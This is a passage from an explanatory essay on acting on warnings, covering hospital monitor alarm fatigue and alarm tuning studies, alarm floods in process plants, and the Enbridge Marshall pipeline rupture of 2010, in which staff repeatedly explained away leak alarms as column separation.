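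In another test, they trained a simulated humanoid on corrections that came with low, average or high delay. It scored highest with low delay, at about 4,170 points, and lowest with high delay, at about 3,340. Late corrections taught it how to recover from a large error but not how to avoid the small ones that led to it. Of these results, this one most strongly favours stepping in early, but the corrections came from a computed supervisor that always knew the right action and lost nothing by taking over. When a needless intervention does no harm, the stopping threshold falls to zero, and any delay is a mistake. The novices in the tunnels, by contrast, often made wrong corrections and could interrupt a robot that was doing well.

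## Hospital monitors and the tuning of alarms

Hospital staff can change how reliable their alarms are, unlike the participants in the chemical plant experiments, whose alarms were set by the researchers. A bedside monitor tracks the heart's electrical activity (electrocardiogram, or ECG), blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen level, and it alerts nurses, who are often in another room. Alarm tuning means changing the monitor's thresholds, delays or filters so that it sounds more or less often. Most hospitals tune their monitors to sound less often, hoping that nurses will respond faster to the remaining alarms.

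### From a measurement to an alarm

The threshold is the simplest setting. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days. The hospital's default upper limit for heart rate was 130 beats a minute. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, with an average rate of 130 to 135. The monitor raised 15,433 alarms for the high rate and 15,296 for the fibrillation, a combined rate of about 211 an hour for six days. Raising the limit to 150 would have stopped most of the high-rate alarms, but the monitor would not have signalled a rise from 135 to 149.

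A delay keeps the monitor quiet until the reading has stayed past the limit for a set time. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a recent observational study in a Kenyan newborn unit, counted 565,413 alarms from the sensors that measure blood oxygen and pulse, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A further 30 seconds of delay would have silenced those alarms and delayed the rest by 30 seconds. Hospitals usually make smaller changes. The intensive care unit in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* lengthened its delay for oxygen alarms from 10 to 15 seconds in 2016 and lowered the limit from 90% to 88%.

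Averaging replaces each reading with the mean of the last few seconds. Suppose a monitor takes one oxygen reading a second, averages the last ten, and sounds when the average is below 90%. If a patient's level drops from 96% to 80%, the alarm sounds after four seconds. If it drops only to 88%, the alarm takes eight seconds, and a three-second glitch at 80% causes no alarm. Averaging therefore delays the alarm less for a large drop than for a small one, while a fixed delay is the same for both. A fixed delay can also miss a recurring problem if its timer restarts whenever the reading recovers. If a patient's oxygen level repeatedly falls to 85% for eight seconds and returns to 96% for two, an alarm with a ten-second delay would never sound, although the average level is about 87%.

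The priority level determines what the nurse hears. On the San Francisco monitors, a crisis alarm beeps continually, a warning gives two beeps, an advisory gives one, and a message appears only as text on the screen. Staff may take much longer to notice an alarm that has been lowered to a message, even though the monitor detects the problem just as quickly. Priority can also be too high. The manufacturer's default for a fairly slow rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers was a message, but the hospital had raised it to a warning, which sounded 4,361 times in the month. About 95% of these alarms were false, and guidelines recommend no treatment even for the true ones, so the hospital changed it back to a message.

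Nurses can adjust the alarm settings for each patient, but they often don't. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* covers 337 patients with heart-rate alarms, apparently from the same month in San Francisco. Staff changed the limits for 51% of them, after a median of 17.9 hours, and typically raised the upper limit by five beats a minute. The changes did not reduce the number of alarms.

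### False alarms and alarms that need no action

Drew and colleagues counted 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists then reviewed all 12,671 alarms of six types that the hospital considered important enough to make audible. They compared each alarm with the full ECG, blood pressure, oxygen readings and medical records, and judged 88.8% to be false.

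| Alarm | Number reviewed | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic, pulseless rhythm) | 158 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (slower rhythm from the lower chambers) | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (very slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 96.7% |

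One patient accounted for 45% of the reviewed alarms, so the overall figure depends heavily on a single person. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of everyone else's were too. The patient's heartbeats looked small in most of the ECG leads, which are different electrical views of the heart, and the monitor failed to count them. They were large enough to count in another lead that the monitor was already recording. The researchers found heartbeats visible in at least one lead in 91% of the false asystole alarms they checked for this. Using every lead to find heartbeats could therefore remove many false alarms without a longer delay or a looser threshold.

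Showing more ECG leads on the bedside screen would also help nurses check alarms. The screen showed only two of the seven. In one false alarm for ventricular tachycardia, probably caused by a patient brushing their teeth, six leads showed what looked like a dangerous rhythm and the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. The seventh was not on the screen, so a nurse who checked the monitor would have seen the same interference that had triggered the alarm.

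A true alarm may still need no action. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from a patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 25 of the episodes lasted ten seconds or longer, and only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died. Three of those five had asked not to be resuscitated or had such an order in their records.

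Requiring ten seconds of tachycardia before the alarm sounded would have removed 143 of these 168 true alarms. Requiring 30 seconds would have removed 13 more, but delayed the alarm for all 12 emergencies by another 20 seconds. Drew and colleagues considered 30 seconds too extreme, even though it matches the treatment guideline. They favoured a one-minute delay for a different alarm, which signals that the heart muscle may be short of blood, because the diagnosis requires a change lasting at least a minute. In the one unit that used this alarm, 91% of the 6,196 alarms lasted less than a minute.

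### How long nurses take to respond

Hospital staff know the cry-wolf effect as alarm fatigue, a term that also covers becoming less responsive to alarms that are true but unimportant. Drew and colleagues recount a death that brought the problem to public attention in 2010. A patient's monitor sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit could recall hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

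Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, placed up to six cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. Physicians then checked whether each alarm was valid (it correctly described the patient's condition) and whether it was actionable (it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation).

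In intensive care, about 76% of the alarms for clinical conditions were valid, but only 12.9% were actionable. On the ward, 39% were valid and 1.0% were actionable. In intensive care, 39% of the oxygen alarms needed action, compared with 1% of the heart-rate alarms, although almost all the heart-rate alarms were valid. Better sensors would do little to reduce the heart-rate alarms that need no action, because most of those alarms are already accurate.

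The researchers measured how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was there. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. On the ward, 1% of alarms needed action, so an immediate visit is worthwhile only if missing a problem is more than 99 times as bad as making a wasted trip. That is easily true for a child who has stopped breathing, but less obvious for a heart-rate alarm, since none of the 266 on the ward needed action. However, the nurses' phones showed only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse down the corridor could not tell which kind of alarm it was.

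Bonafide and colleagues then compared response times with the number of alarms in the previous two hours that came from the same patient's equipment and needed no action.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: time by which 75% had a response | Ward: median response | Ward: time by which 75% had a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
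| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response took ten times as long after 80 or more such alarms as after fewer than 30, although the highest group contained only 27 alarms. On the ward, the median barely changed and was lowest in the highest group. The slow responses did differ there, and a quarter of alarms in that group went unanswered for nearly an hour or more. Those long waits matter more than the median when a patient's condition worsens quickly.

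### Whether the alarms cause the delay

The pattern fits alarm fatigue, but there are other explanations. Sicker or more restless patients set off more alarms and may also keep the nurse busier. A nurse who has just examined a child and found nothing wrong has good reason to take the next alarm less seriously. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) found that nurses rely on clinical details and context to decide how to respond. Bonafide and colleagues adjusted for differences in speed between nurses, but their sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. They also deliberately approached nurses whose patients had many alarms, and four of the 36 nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras.

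In a second study from the same hospital, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017) examined more of these factors by filming 551 hours of care for 100 children by 38 nurses on a medical unit. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, responses were fastest early in the shift and among nurses who had less than a year's experience or were caring for only one patient. Nurses also came faster if an earlier alarm had needed an intervention, or if the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm.

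Several of these factors have little to do with the number of false alarms. A nurse with one patient has fewer competing tasks, and in the plant experiments adding a third task brought back the cry-wolf effect although the alarms had not changed. The quick response to lethal rhythms also suggests that nurses were still telling alarms apart. Slower responses late in a shift, however, could come from tiredness, hours of alarms, or both. Filming cannot separate these causes, but a trial could if it randomly assigned some units to quieter settings and timed the responses in all of them.

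The reason nurses respond slowly matters for tuning. Adding 15 seconds to the monitor's delay lengthens a typical 9.8-minute response on the ward by less than 3%, and if fewer alarms led nurses to respond just 15 seconds faster on average, that would make up for the added delay. If nurses are slow because they have too many patients, the same change adds 15 seconds to the response to every real emergency and saves no time. The added seconds are also a larger share of the response time for lethal rhythms, which already get a faster response.

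### Boston Medical Center's quieter unit

Boston Medical Center ran one of the best-known programmes to retune alarms. *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*, from ECRI, a non-profit that evaluates medical devices, describes the six-week pilot on a cardiology unit. Many of the unit's alarms warned of a high or low heart rate and stopped by themselves when the reading returned to normal. Nurses told the hospital's task force that they were reluctant to leave other patients for these alarms. They expected that the alarm would reset itself or, if it continued, that a less busy colleague would go. Since nobody dealt with the cause, the same alarm kept coming back.

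The task force decided that every audible alarm should require immediate action. It turned some warnings into visual messages and raised the heart-rate warnings to crisis level, so that a nurse had to view each one and act on it. If the patient was well, the nurse was to adjust the limits to suit that patient once a second nurse agreed, with a physician's order to follow. The hospital also lowered the default low heart-rate limit from 50 to 45 beats a minute and raised the high limit from 120 to 130. Staff replaced the electrodes every day.

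According to Becker's Hospital Review, the number of audible alarms fell 89%, from 87,823 a week in the two weeks before the pilot to 9,967 a week during it. The hospital made all the changes at once, and ECRI describes no comparison unit, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The electrode changes may have mattered least, since Drew and colleagues found poor signal quality in only about 9% of the false alarms they reviewed in San Francisco. The rule that a nurse must deal with each heart-rate alarm probably mattered more, because one needless visit could prevent dozens of repeat alarms. Part of the drop came from conditions that still occur but now appear only as a message, which staff miss unless someone looks at the screen.

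Other retuning has achieved less. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit that changed several limits, added ten seconds of averaging to its oxygen readings, turned down the volume of its less urgent alarms and switched off the alarm for pauses in the heartbeat. The paper concludes that new settings and ordinary staff training were not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Switching an alarm off is also riskier than delaying it. In San Francisco, 88% of the pause alarms were false, but the other 272 were true, and without an alarm, noticing each of those pauses would have depended on somebody watching the monitor.

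### Whether the pilot could have detected harm

ECRI reports that the Boston pilot did not reduce patient safety. Patient satisfaction improved, and nurses said they felt less drained. ECRI gives no response times, so it is unclear whether nurses reached real emergencies sooner.

Six weeks on one unit is also far too short to rule out an increase in missed emergencies. Suppose the unit normally misses one emergency a year. If the new settings tripled that rate, there would still be a 71% chance of missing none in six weeks. Even with a tenfold increase, the chance would be 32%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, with a 5% risk of a false finding, the hospital would need about nine years of data from one unit, even if it already knew the normal rate exactly.

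Pooling units makes this more practical. Boston extended the approach to its nine other telemetry areas, where staff monitor patients' hearts remotely, so a year of careful records from all ten might be enough under the same assumptions. ECRI later relayed the hospital's report that its medical-surgical telemetry units had had no incident reports or code blues (emergency calls for cardiac or respiratory arrest) since the pilot. This is more reassuring than six weeks without incident. But staff can file an incident report only if somebody realises that an alarm went unanswered or never sounded, and quieter settings can make that harder to notice. A stronger test would be to review the stored heart rhythms of every patient who deteriorated and measure how much earlier an alarm would have sounded under the old settings.

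### Alerts that predict an illness

Some hospital alerts are meant to predict deterioration from many measurements at once. One target is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. ECRI describes an early warning system that Boston Medical Center had built into its electronic medical records by 2018. The hospital chose the measurements and thresholds to suit its own patients. It directed the alerts to critical care nurses, who had the time and authority to assess the flagged patients and start treatment.

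Prediction alerts are harder to check than monitor alarms. A nurse can tell at a glance that a patient with an asystole alarm is awake and talking, but a patient with early sepsis may look much like one with a minor infection, and laboratory tests take time. The alerts are also harder to evaluate. If a patient receives antibiotics after an alert and never develops sepsis, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked. If the alert comes after a doctor has already ordered antibiotics, it counts as correct but saves no time. Accuracy figures alone cannot resolve either problem. A fair trial would run the system on every unit, show the alerts only on units chosen at random, and compare time to treatment and deaths.

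### Alarm limits in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants start from how many alarms one person can handle. The main guides are EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (fourth edition, 2024), from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' institution, summarizes their targets. In steady operation, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes, because it takes about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. More than two alarms in ten minutes is poor. About 80% of alarms should be low priority and only 5% high.

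By this measure, the San Francisco units were noisy. Their 187 audible alarms per bed per day come to 1.3 every ten minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear 2.6, which is above the plant limit even without counting other equipment. The comparison is rough because many of those alarms needed no response, whereas a plant alarm is supposed to require one. Plants often exceed the target too. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports a study of 37 consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms every ten minutes in normal operation.

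Average alarm rates are a poor guide to emergencies. When one part of a plant fails, pressures, flows and levels elsewhere pass their limits, and each sets off an alarm. Engineers call it an alarm flood when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and the flood lasts until fewer than five arrive in ten minutes. A briefing note from HPOG, an oil and gas group concerned with human performance, compares the recommended peak of 10 alarms in ten minutes with actual peaks of 180 to 350 in different industries. At 350, an operator has less than two seconds for each alarm. Most of these alarms may be true, so tuning that only removes false alarms would not help much. The operator needs fewer alarms per fault and a display that makes the original fault easy to find.

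Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced an overload of this kind before an explosion on 24 July 1994. According to a summary by Britain's safety regulator HSE, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no overview of the process, and the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, an article by the consultancy Human Reliability, adds that the investigation identified poor prioritisation of alarms and a delayed response as contributing factors.

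IChemE concluded that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor. But HSE also lists attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and fewer alarms would not necessarily have prevented those. A stop rule could require a shutdown if, for example, more than 20 alarms arrive in ten minutes and the operators cannot identify the cause. They would then not have to find the alarm that explained the flood before shutting down.

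## The Enbridge pipeline rupture of 2010 and the explaining away of warnings

When one of Enbridge's oil pipelines broke open near Marshall, Michigan, on 25 July 2010, the Canadian company already required staff to shut a line down if they could not resolve an abnormal condition within ten minutes. But staff did not recognise the break for more than 17 hours, and they restarted the line twice in that time. They had seen the alarms and discussed them, but attributed them to a harmless cause.

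A reframed warning is one that people notice but explain as something harmless. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, reframing can happen even when people respond promptly. At Enbridge, an analyst examined the first leak alarm and gave the operator an explanation within about two minutes, an excellent response by the measure used for the nurses in Philadelphia.

### Seventeen hours

The fullest account is *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The pipeline, Line 6B, carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Operators ran it from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. On the Sunday of the accident, an operator was shutting it down for ten hours to suit the delivery schedule, stopping the pumps one after another in the direction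 of flow. At 5:58 p.m., as he reached the last pump, the pipe split along more than six feet of its length, about 0.6 miles beyond the Marshall pump station.

Three alarms appeared almost at once, for an invalid pressure reading, low pressure at the station's inlet and an automatic shutdown of the station. The operator sent his own stop command to Marshall within the same few seconds, so the automatic shutdown looked like part of the planned one. By 6:03 he had received seven more pressure alarms and a severe alarm from the leak detection software.

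This software, the Material Balance System, compared the metered flow with the flow predicted by a model of the pipeline. It gave separate alarms for imbalances over periods of 5 minutes, 20 minutes and 2 hours, and the 5-minute alarm indicated the largest leaks. Enbridge did not train its operators to use the software, so a specialist analyst interpreted the alarms for them. At 6:05 the analyst told the operator that the cause was column separation, a bubble of vapour in the pipe.

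The leak alarm then cleared. The operator and his mentor later told investigators that this ended their concern about the low pressure at Marshall. But the alarm had cleared because the oil had stopped flowing, which left the software no imbalance to measure. The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero all night.

A new shift took over at about 8 p.m. Its operator knew that the Niles pump station, upstream of Marshall, was closed for an inspection, and he expected a difficult start. He restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. and received a leak alarm at 4:12, which a second analyst again attributed to column separation. By 4:24 two more leak alarms had come in, and the pressure just beyond Marshall was below 1 pound per square inch (psi), compared with a peak of 486 just before the break. His shift lead and the analyst told him to keep pumping so that oil would fill the gap. He told a colleague at the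 Sarnia terminal that either the line had drained or it was leaking. At about 5:00 he reported that oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour. Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart, and he shut the line down at 5:03.

At 6:35 the shift lead and the analyst discussed the problem with the supervisor on call. The supervisor said they could treat the alarms as a leak, or as column separation and try again. The analyst called the leak alarm "false", because the software was unreliable during column separation, and the supervisor favoured trying again. The Sarnia operator later said he had suggested a leak that morning and the analyst had dismissed it. The second restart lasted from 7:20 to 7:52. The alarms returned, and the pressure never rose above 4 psi. Just before the end of his shift, the operator told Sarnia that it looked like a leak and that "something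 about this feels wrong".

The next operator looked through the records, found that pressure at Marshall had fallen sharply during the previous evening's shutdown, and told his shift lead. At 10:16 a second shift lead asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager thought not. He suspected a fault in the computer or the instruments, and said that if the pipe had ruptured, somebody would have smelled the oil and phoned. He did not object to a third start. At 11:17 a gas utility worker phoned to report oil in a creek, and within a minute staff had closed the valves on either side of the break.

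| Step | Time | Time since the first signal |
|---|---|---|
| First pressure alarms | 5:58 p.m. | 0 |
| Operator sees the alarms | 5:58 p.m. | Under a minute |
| Leak alarm, and an analyst's explanation | 6:03 to 6:05 p.m. | 5 to 7 minutes |
| Staff accept that there is a leak and decide to isolate it | 11:17 a.m. | 17 hours 19 minutes |
| Valves close | 11:18 a.m. | 17 hours 20 minutes |

Nearly all of the delay in intervening was the time operators took to believe the warnings. They noticed the warnings within seconds and already had the authority to shut a line down, and the valves closed quickly once somebody gave the order.

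### What the restarts cost

The pipeline released an estimated 843,444 gallons of oil, almost all of it after the first alarm, which came within seconds of the break. Enbridge pumped in 683,436 gallons, equal to 81% of the total, during the two restarts, which lasted 59 and 32 minutes. That is an average of about 7,500 gallons a minute. The remaining 160,008 gallons average about 170 gallons a minute over the other 15 hours and 49 minutes. The split is approximate because some of the pumped oil may have refilled parts of the pipe that had drained overnight.

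Pumping therefore did about 45 times as much damage per minute as leaving the line shut down. Cleanup had cost about $767 million by October 2011. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with crude oil exposure, but nobody died.

When people are unsure and wait, the system usually keeps running, as the plant did in the chlorine example. Line 6B was already shut down at 4:00 a.m., so waiting would have kept it off. If its staff had waited until they were sure it was intact, most of the oil would have stayed in the pipe. Instead, they required proof of a leak to keep it shut, and they restarted it twice.

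### Why a leak looks like column separation

Oil turns to vapour if its pressure falls low enough. This commonly happens where a pipeline crosses high ground, because the pressure is lowest there. The pocket of vapour separates the oil into two columns, and oil pumped in from upstream has to fill the pocket before it can push on the oil beyond. Until it does, more oil enters the line than leaves it, and the pressure downstream stays low. Operators usually raise the pressure, by pumping harder or partly closing a valve downstream, until the vapour turns back into liquid and the columns join.

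A large leak produces the same readings, because oil goes missing and the pressure stays low. It can also cause real column separation, because the escaping oil leaves a void. The analysts may therefore have been right that the pipe contained vapour, but they were wrong about the cause, and the remedy for ordinary column separation makes a leak worse.

This confusion also undermined the leak detector. The software's model assumed a pipe full of liquid, so analysts were instructed to treat its results as unreliable when it showed vapour. A leak big enough to empty part of the pipe would both set off the alarm and give the analyst a reason to disregard it.

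The operators could have used the terrain around Marshall to help tell column separation from a rupture. Between Marshall and the next pump station, the land rose by about 30 feet overall and by no more than 100 feet at any point, so ordinary column separation was unlikely there. The operators could call up an elevation profile on their screens, but the NTSB found that they did not check it, or the history of pressures and alarms, before accepting the analysts' explanation.

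### How one explanation absorbed each new sign

Column separation was a reasonable first guess during a shutdown. Staff then used it, with small additions, to account for everything that followed.

| What staff saw or heard | How they explained it |
|---|---|
| Leak alarm during the shutdown | Column separation |
| Leak alarm clears | The problem has passed |
| Little pressure after the first restart | The line drained overnight, and Niles is closed |
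| More leak alarms | Column separation, which makes the software unreliable |
| Most of the oil fails to arrive | The separation is severe, so oil is still filling the line |
| Nobody phones to report oil | There is no leak |

Some of the additions were true. Niles was closed, and during the first restart the second analyst discovered that he had not adjusted the leak detection software for the closure, which might have produced extra signs of column separation. Having a real reason to doubt the software made it easier to set aside the pressure readings and delivery figures too, even though they did not depend on it.

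Warnings from one shift did not reach the next. Enbridge required staff to pass on certain information at handover, but only by word of mouth. According to the NTSB's factual report *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)* (2012), the night operator said that nobody had told him about the evening's alarms or low pressures. He therefore treated the 4:12 alarm as a new event during a difficult start. It was the third operator who found the fall in pressure, after he went back to the original records.

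The analyst's word also carried more authority than his job gave him. Enbridge had created the position in 2008, and one operator told investigators that the analysts had gone from judging whether the software was working to judging whether a line should shut down. Their instructions, however, were to say that the software was unreliable if it showed vapour, and to leave the decision to start the line to the operator. But the control room expected a verdict of "valid" or "false", so operators took an analyst's inability to rule out a leak as an all-clear. The second analyst later said that it was the operator's job to judge from the pressures whether there was a leak, but the operators treated the analyst's interpretation as conclusive.

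Nobody above them corrected this. Enbridge chose its shift leads mainly for leadership skills and did not regularly test their technical knowledge. The supervisor on call deferred to the analyst. The NTSB compares this deference with a 1990 collision at Detroit airport, in which a captain who had just returned to flying relied on his first officer to navigate on the ground, and the first officer unknowingly guided the aircraft onto an active runway.

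The lack of calls to Enbridge from Marshall misled the regional manager, because people there had been calling 911 instead. At 9:25 p.m. a resident reported a very strong smell of natural gas or perhaps crude oil. Firefighters searched with a gas detector that would probably not register oil unless it was very close to the source, found nothing and left at 10:54. Over the 14 hours after the first call, seven more people reported similar smells, and dispatchers repeatedly told callers that the fire department had already investigated. The lack of calls to Enbridge would have been good evidence against a rupture only if people who smelled oil knew whom to call, and in a 2009 survey just 23% of people living near pipelines felt very well informed about them.

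### The ten-minute rule

Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, and adopted its ten-minute rule as a result. In March of that year, its Line 3 broke at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and released 1.7 million gallons of oil. Staff in Edmonton blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. Afterwards the company told the regulator that operators would shut a line down if they could not explain an abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes.

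Under that wording, the time limit no longer applies once somebody gives a reason, even a wrong one, and in 1991 the staff had given two. The 2010 procedure for leak alarms still had this weakness, because it required a shutdown only if the analysis was unfinished after ten minutes. The analysts usually had an explanation sooner than that, so the limit seldom forced a shutdown.

Other procedures were stricter. For suspected column separation, the operator had to shut the line down if the columns had not rejoined within ten minutes. Staff then had to close the main valves and have someone in the field check for a leak before a restart. The ten-minute limit is a better stop rule because it depends on a pressure reading, not on how convincing an explanation sounds. A procedure for comparing volumes called for the response to a confirmed leak if more than 10% of the oil went missing, and about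 80% went missing in the first restart. Another procedure required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls if three or more signs from a list of leak indications appeared. The NTSB counts three such signs by 6:03 on the first evening.

During the first restart, a colleague of the night operator pointed one of the shift leads to a draft procedure that Enbridge had circulated for comment in May. It covered starting a line with a known column separation. Before starting the line, the operator was to calculate how long the gap would take to fill, and the ten-minute limit would begin only after that time had passed. The colleague had used the procedure once, on a line that staff had deliberately drained into storage tanks, so they knew why it was partly empty. On Line 6B, staff were guessing at both the cause and the size of the gap, and the shift lead made his estimate while the pumps were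 already running.

If the count began at the 4:04 start, the draft rule would have allowed pumping until 4:34, and the approved rule until 4:14. Even if it began at 4:24, when the operator reported the missing pressure, the draft rule's limit ran out at 4:54, before the line stopped at 5:03. His estimate that the pressure would return in about 20 minutes if column separation was the cause could still have been very useful, because it gave staff a way to test that explanation. When the pressure did not return, they concluded that the separation was worse than they had thought.

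At the average rate, ten minutes of pumping would have released about 75,000 gallons. If staff had then followed the rule and sent someone to look before restarting, they would have avoided spilling about 608,000 gallons, nearly nine-tenths of what the pumping released.

One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. Filling a real gap can take longer than that, so the rule must sometimes have required staff to stop a sound pipeline just before the pressure came back. Each time they carried on and the pressure recovered, they had a little more reason to think that the limit did not apply to column separation. The NTSB compares this to the Challenger space shuttle accident, in which, according to Diane Vaughan's study, early departures from technical requirements made later ones seem normal. Enbridge's managers still believed that the rule would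 keep any leak small, and the company's worst-case spill estimates assumed that staff would recognise a rupture and close the valves within eight minutes.

### How the evidence should have added up

Bayes' rule shows how much each new sign should have changed the staff's minds. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose that one in every 1,000 leak alarms that look like column separation comes from a rupture and the rest are harmless. The odds of a rupture then start at 1 to 999. Each new sign multiplies those odds by the chance of seeing it if the pipe has ruptured, divided by the chance of seeing it if the separation is harmless.

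| Observation | Chance if ruptured | Chance if harmless | Probability of a rupture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak alarm during the shutdown | (starting point) | (starting point) | 0.1% |
| Alarm clears when the flow stops | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Pressure stays at zero on flat ground | 90% | 18% | 0.5% |
| No pressure ten minutes after the restart | 95% | 19% | 2.4% |
| Still none after an hour, and most of the oil is missing | 90% | 4.5% | 33% |
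| Second restart fails in the same way | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The cleared alarm doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because it would have cleared in either. The supervisor of the analysts' group told investigators that this was common knowledge, but neither the operators' nor the analysts' procedures mentioned it. The second restart counts for less than the first because it mostly repeats the same test. The table leaves out the many leak alarms on Monday morning for a similar reason, since they all came from one piece of software measuring one imbalance.

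Explaining each observation separately gives a different result. If staff decide, after the fact, that low pressure or missing oil is normal for column separation, they are in effect putting the same figure in both middle columns. Each warning then multiplies the odds of a rupture by one, so the probability stays at 0.1% however many warnings arrive. Calling the separation "severe" has the same effect unless staff also take into account that severe cases are rarer than ordinary ones.

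An operator who takes over without knowing that the pressure stayed at zero overnight would underestimate the odds of a rupture by a factor of five. After ten minutes of pumping, he would put the probability at 0.5% instead of 2.4%, and after an hour, at 9% instead of 33%.

Whether a 2.4% probability justifies stopping depends on the stopping threshold, which depends on the costs. Enbridge reported $13.2 million in lost revenue from the accident, and Line 6B was out of service for about 63 days, so each day lost roughly $210,000. The 1991 cleanup cost $7.5 million. If stopping for a day would avoid a loss of that size, it pays at any probability above about 2.7%, which the invented figures nearly reach after ten minutes. If it would avoid the $767 million cost of the Marshall cleanup, the threshold falls to about 0.03%, and stopping pays from the first alarm. Nobody could have known the Marshall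 cost in advance, and the revenue estimate ignores the costs to refineries waiting for the oil.

Sending someone to look would have been far cheaper than stopping the line for a day. The line was already idle for ten hours on Sunday night and for more than two hours between the restarts, so a visit would not have interrupted operations. Enbridge had a maintenance shop in Marshall, and one of its employees confirmed that there was oil 24 minutes after the utility worker's call. Even a 0.1% chance of avoiding a $7.5 million cleanup is worth $7,500 on average, well above the cost of a short drive.

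### Hindsight and the alarms that were harmless

Readers of an accident report know how it ends, so the right clues look obvious and the people who missed them look foolish. The Los Angeles Times' *NTSB report* (2012) quotes NTSB chairwoman Debbie Hersman comparing Enbridge's staff to the Keystone Kops, the bungling policemen of silent comedies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Michigan oil spill compounded by poor safety procedures* (2012) reports Enbridge's reply that the operators "were trying to do the right thing".

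The record partly supports that reply. The evening operator was responsible for Line 6B and three other pipelines, and the control system used the same sound for every alarm. Shutting a line down disturbs the pressure even without a rupture. During the restart, the night operator was also dealing with a valve that had lost communication and a pump station he could not use.

Accident reports also cover only cases that ended badly. The NTSB had no reason to investigate the occasions when an analyst blamed column separation, the operator kept pumping and the pressure came back. A 2005 NTSB study found that controllers were slow to recognise the leak in 10 of 13 pipeline accidents. This shows that delay is common when a leak does serious damage, but not how often an analyst who blames column separation is right.

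Enbridge's analysts seem to have been right nearly always when they attributed alarms to column separation. The second analyst estimated that column separation caused three in five of the calls he received in a typical 12-hour shift. Analysts averaged between 1.6 and 4.2 calls a shift in 2010, or about 1,200 to 3,100 a year, of which perhaps 700 to 1,800 were due to column separation. Large ruptures were years apart, so a starting figure of one rupture in 1,000 such alarms may be too high. The NTSB accepts that this experience made it natural for staff to assume column separation.

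The base rate for Enbridge's whole network was a poor guide to the alarms of 25 and 26 July, because staff had no record of a harmless alarm from the same section of Line 6B. Enbridge's records contained no leak alarms attributed to column separation on the line before July 2009, when the company lowered the pressure at Marshall. They contained three in the following year, all from the section downstream of Marshall, with the signs of separation at a terminal much further along the line. The alarms on 25 and 26 July came from the section upstream.

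Hindsight weakens some of the NTSB's conclusions more than others. If the pressure had returned at 7:40 a.m., the supervisor's deference to the analyst might have looked like sensible use of a specialist. The finding that staff had come to tolerate breaches of procedure rests largely on two restarts and one operator's remark. Enbridge could test it by using control-room records to find every occasion on which an operator pumped for more than ten minutes without restoring the pressure, then counting how many ended in recovery and how many in a leak.

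Enbridge's staff could not have known that the pipe was broken, but they had enough reason to stop and check before pumping again. The company had written the ten-minute rule 19 years earlier, after a nearly identical error. The night operator and the Sarnia operator both suspected a leak, and staff had the delivery figures before the second restart.

### What changed afterwards

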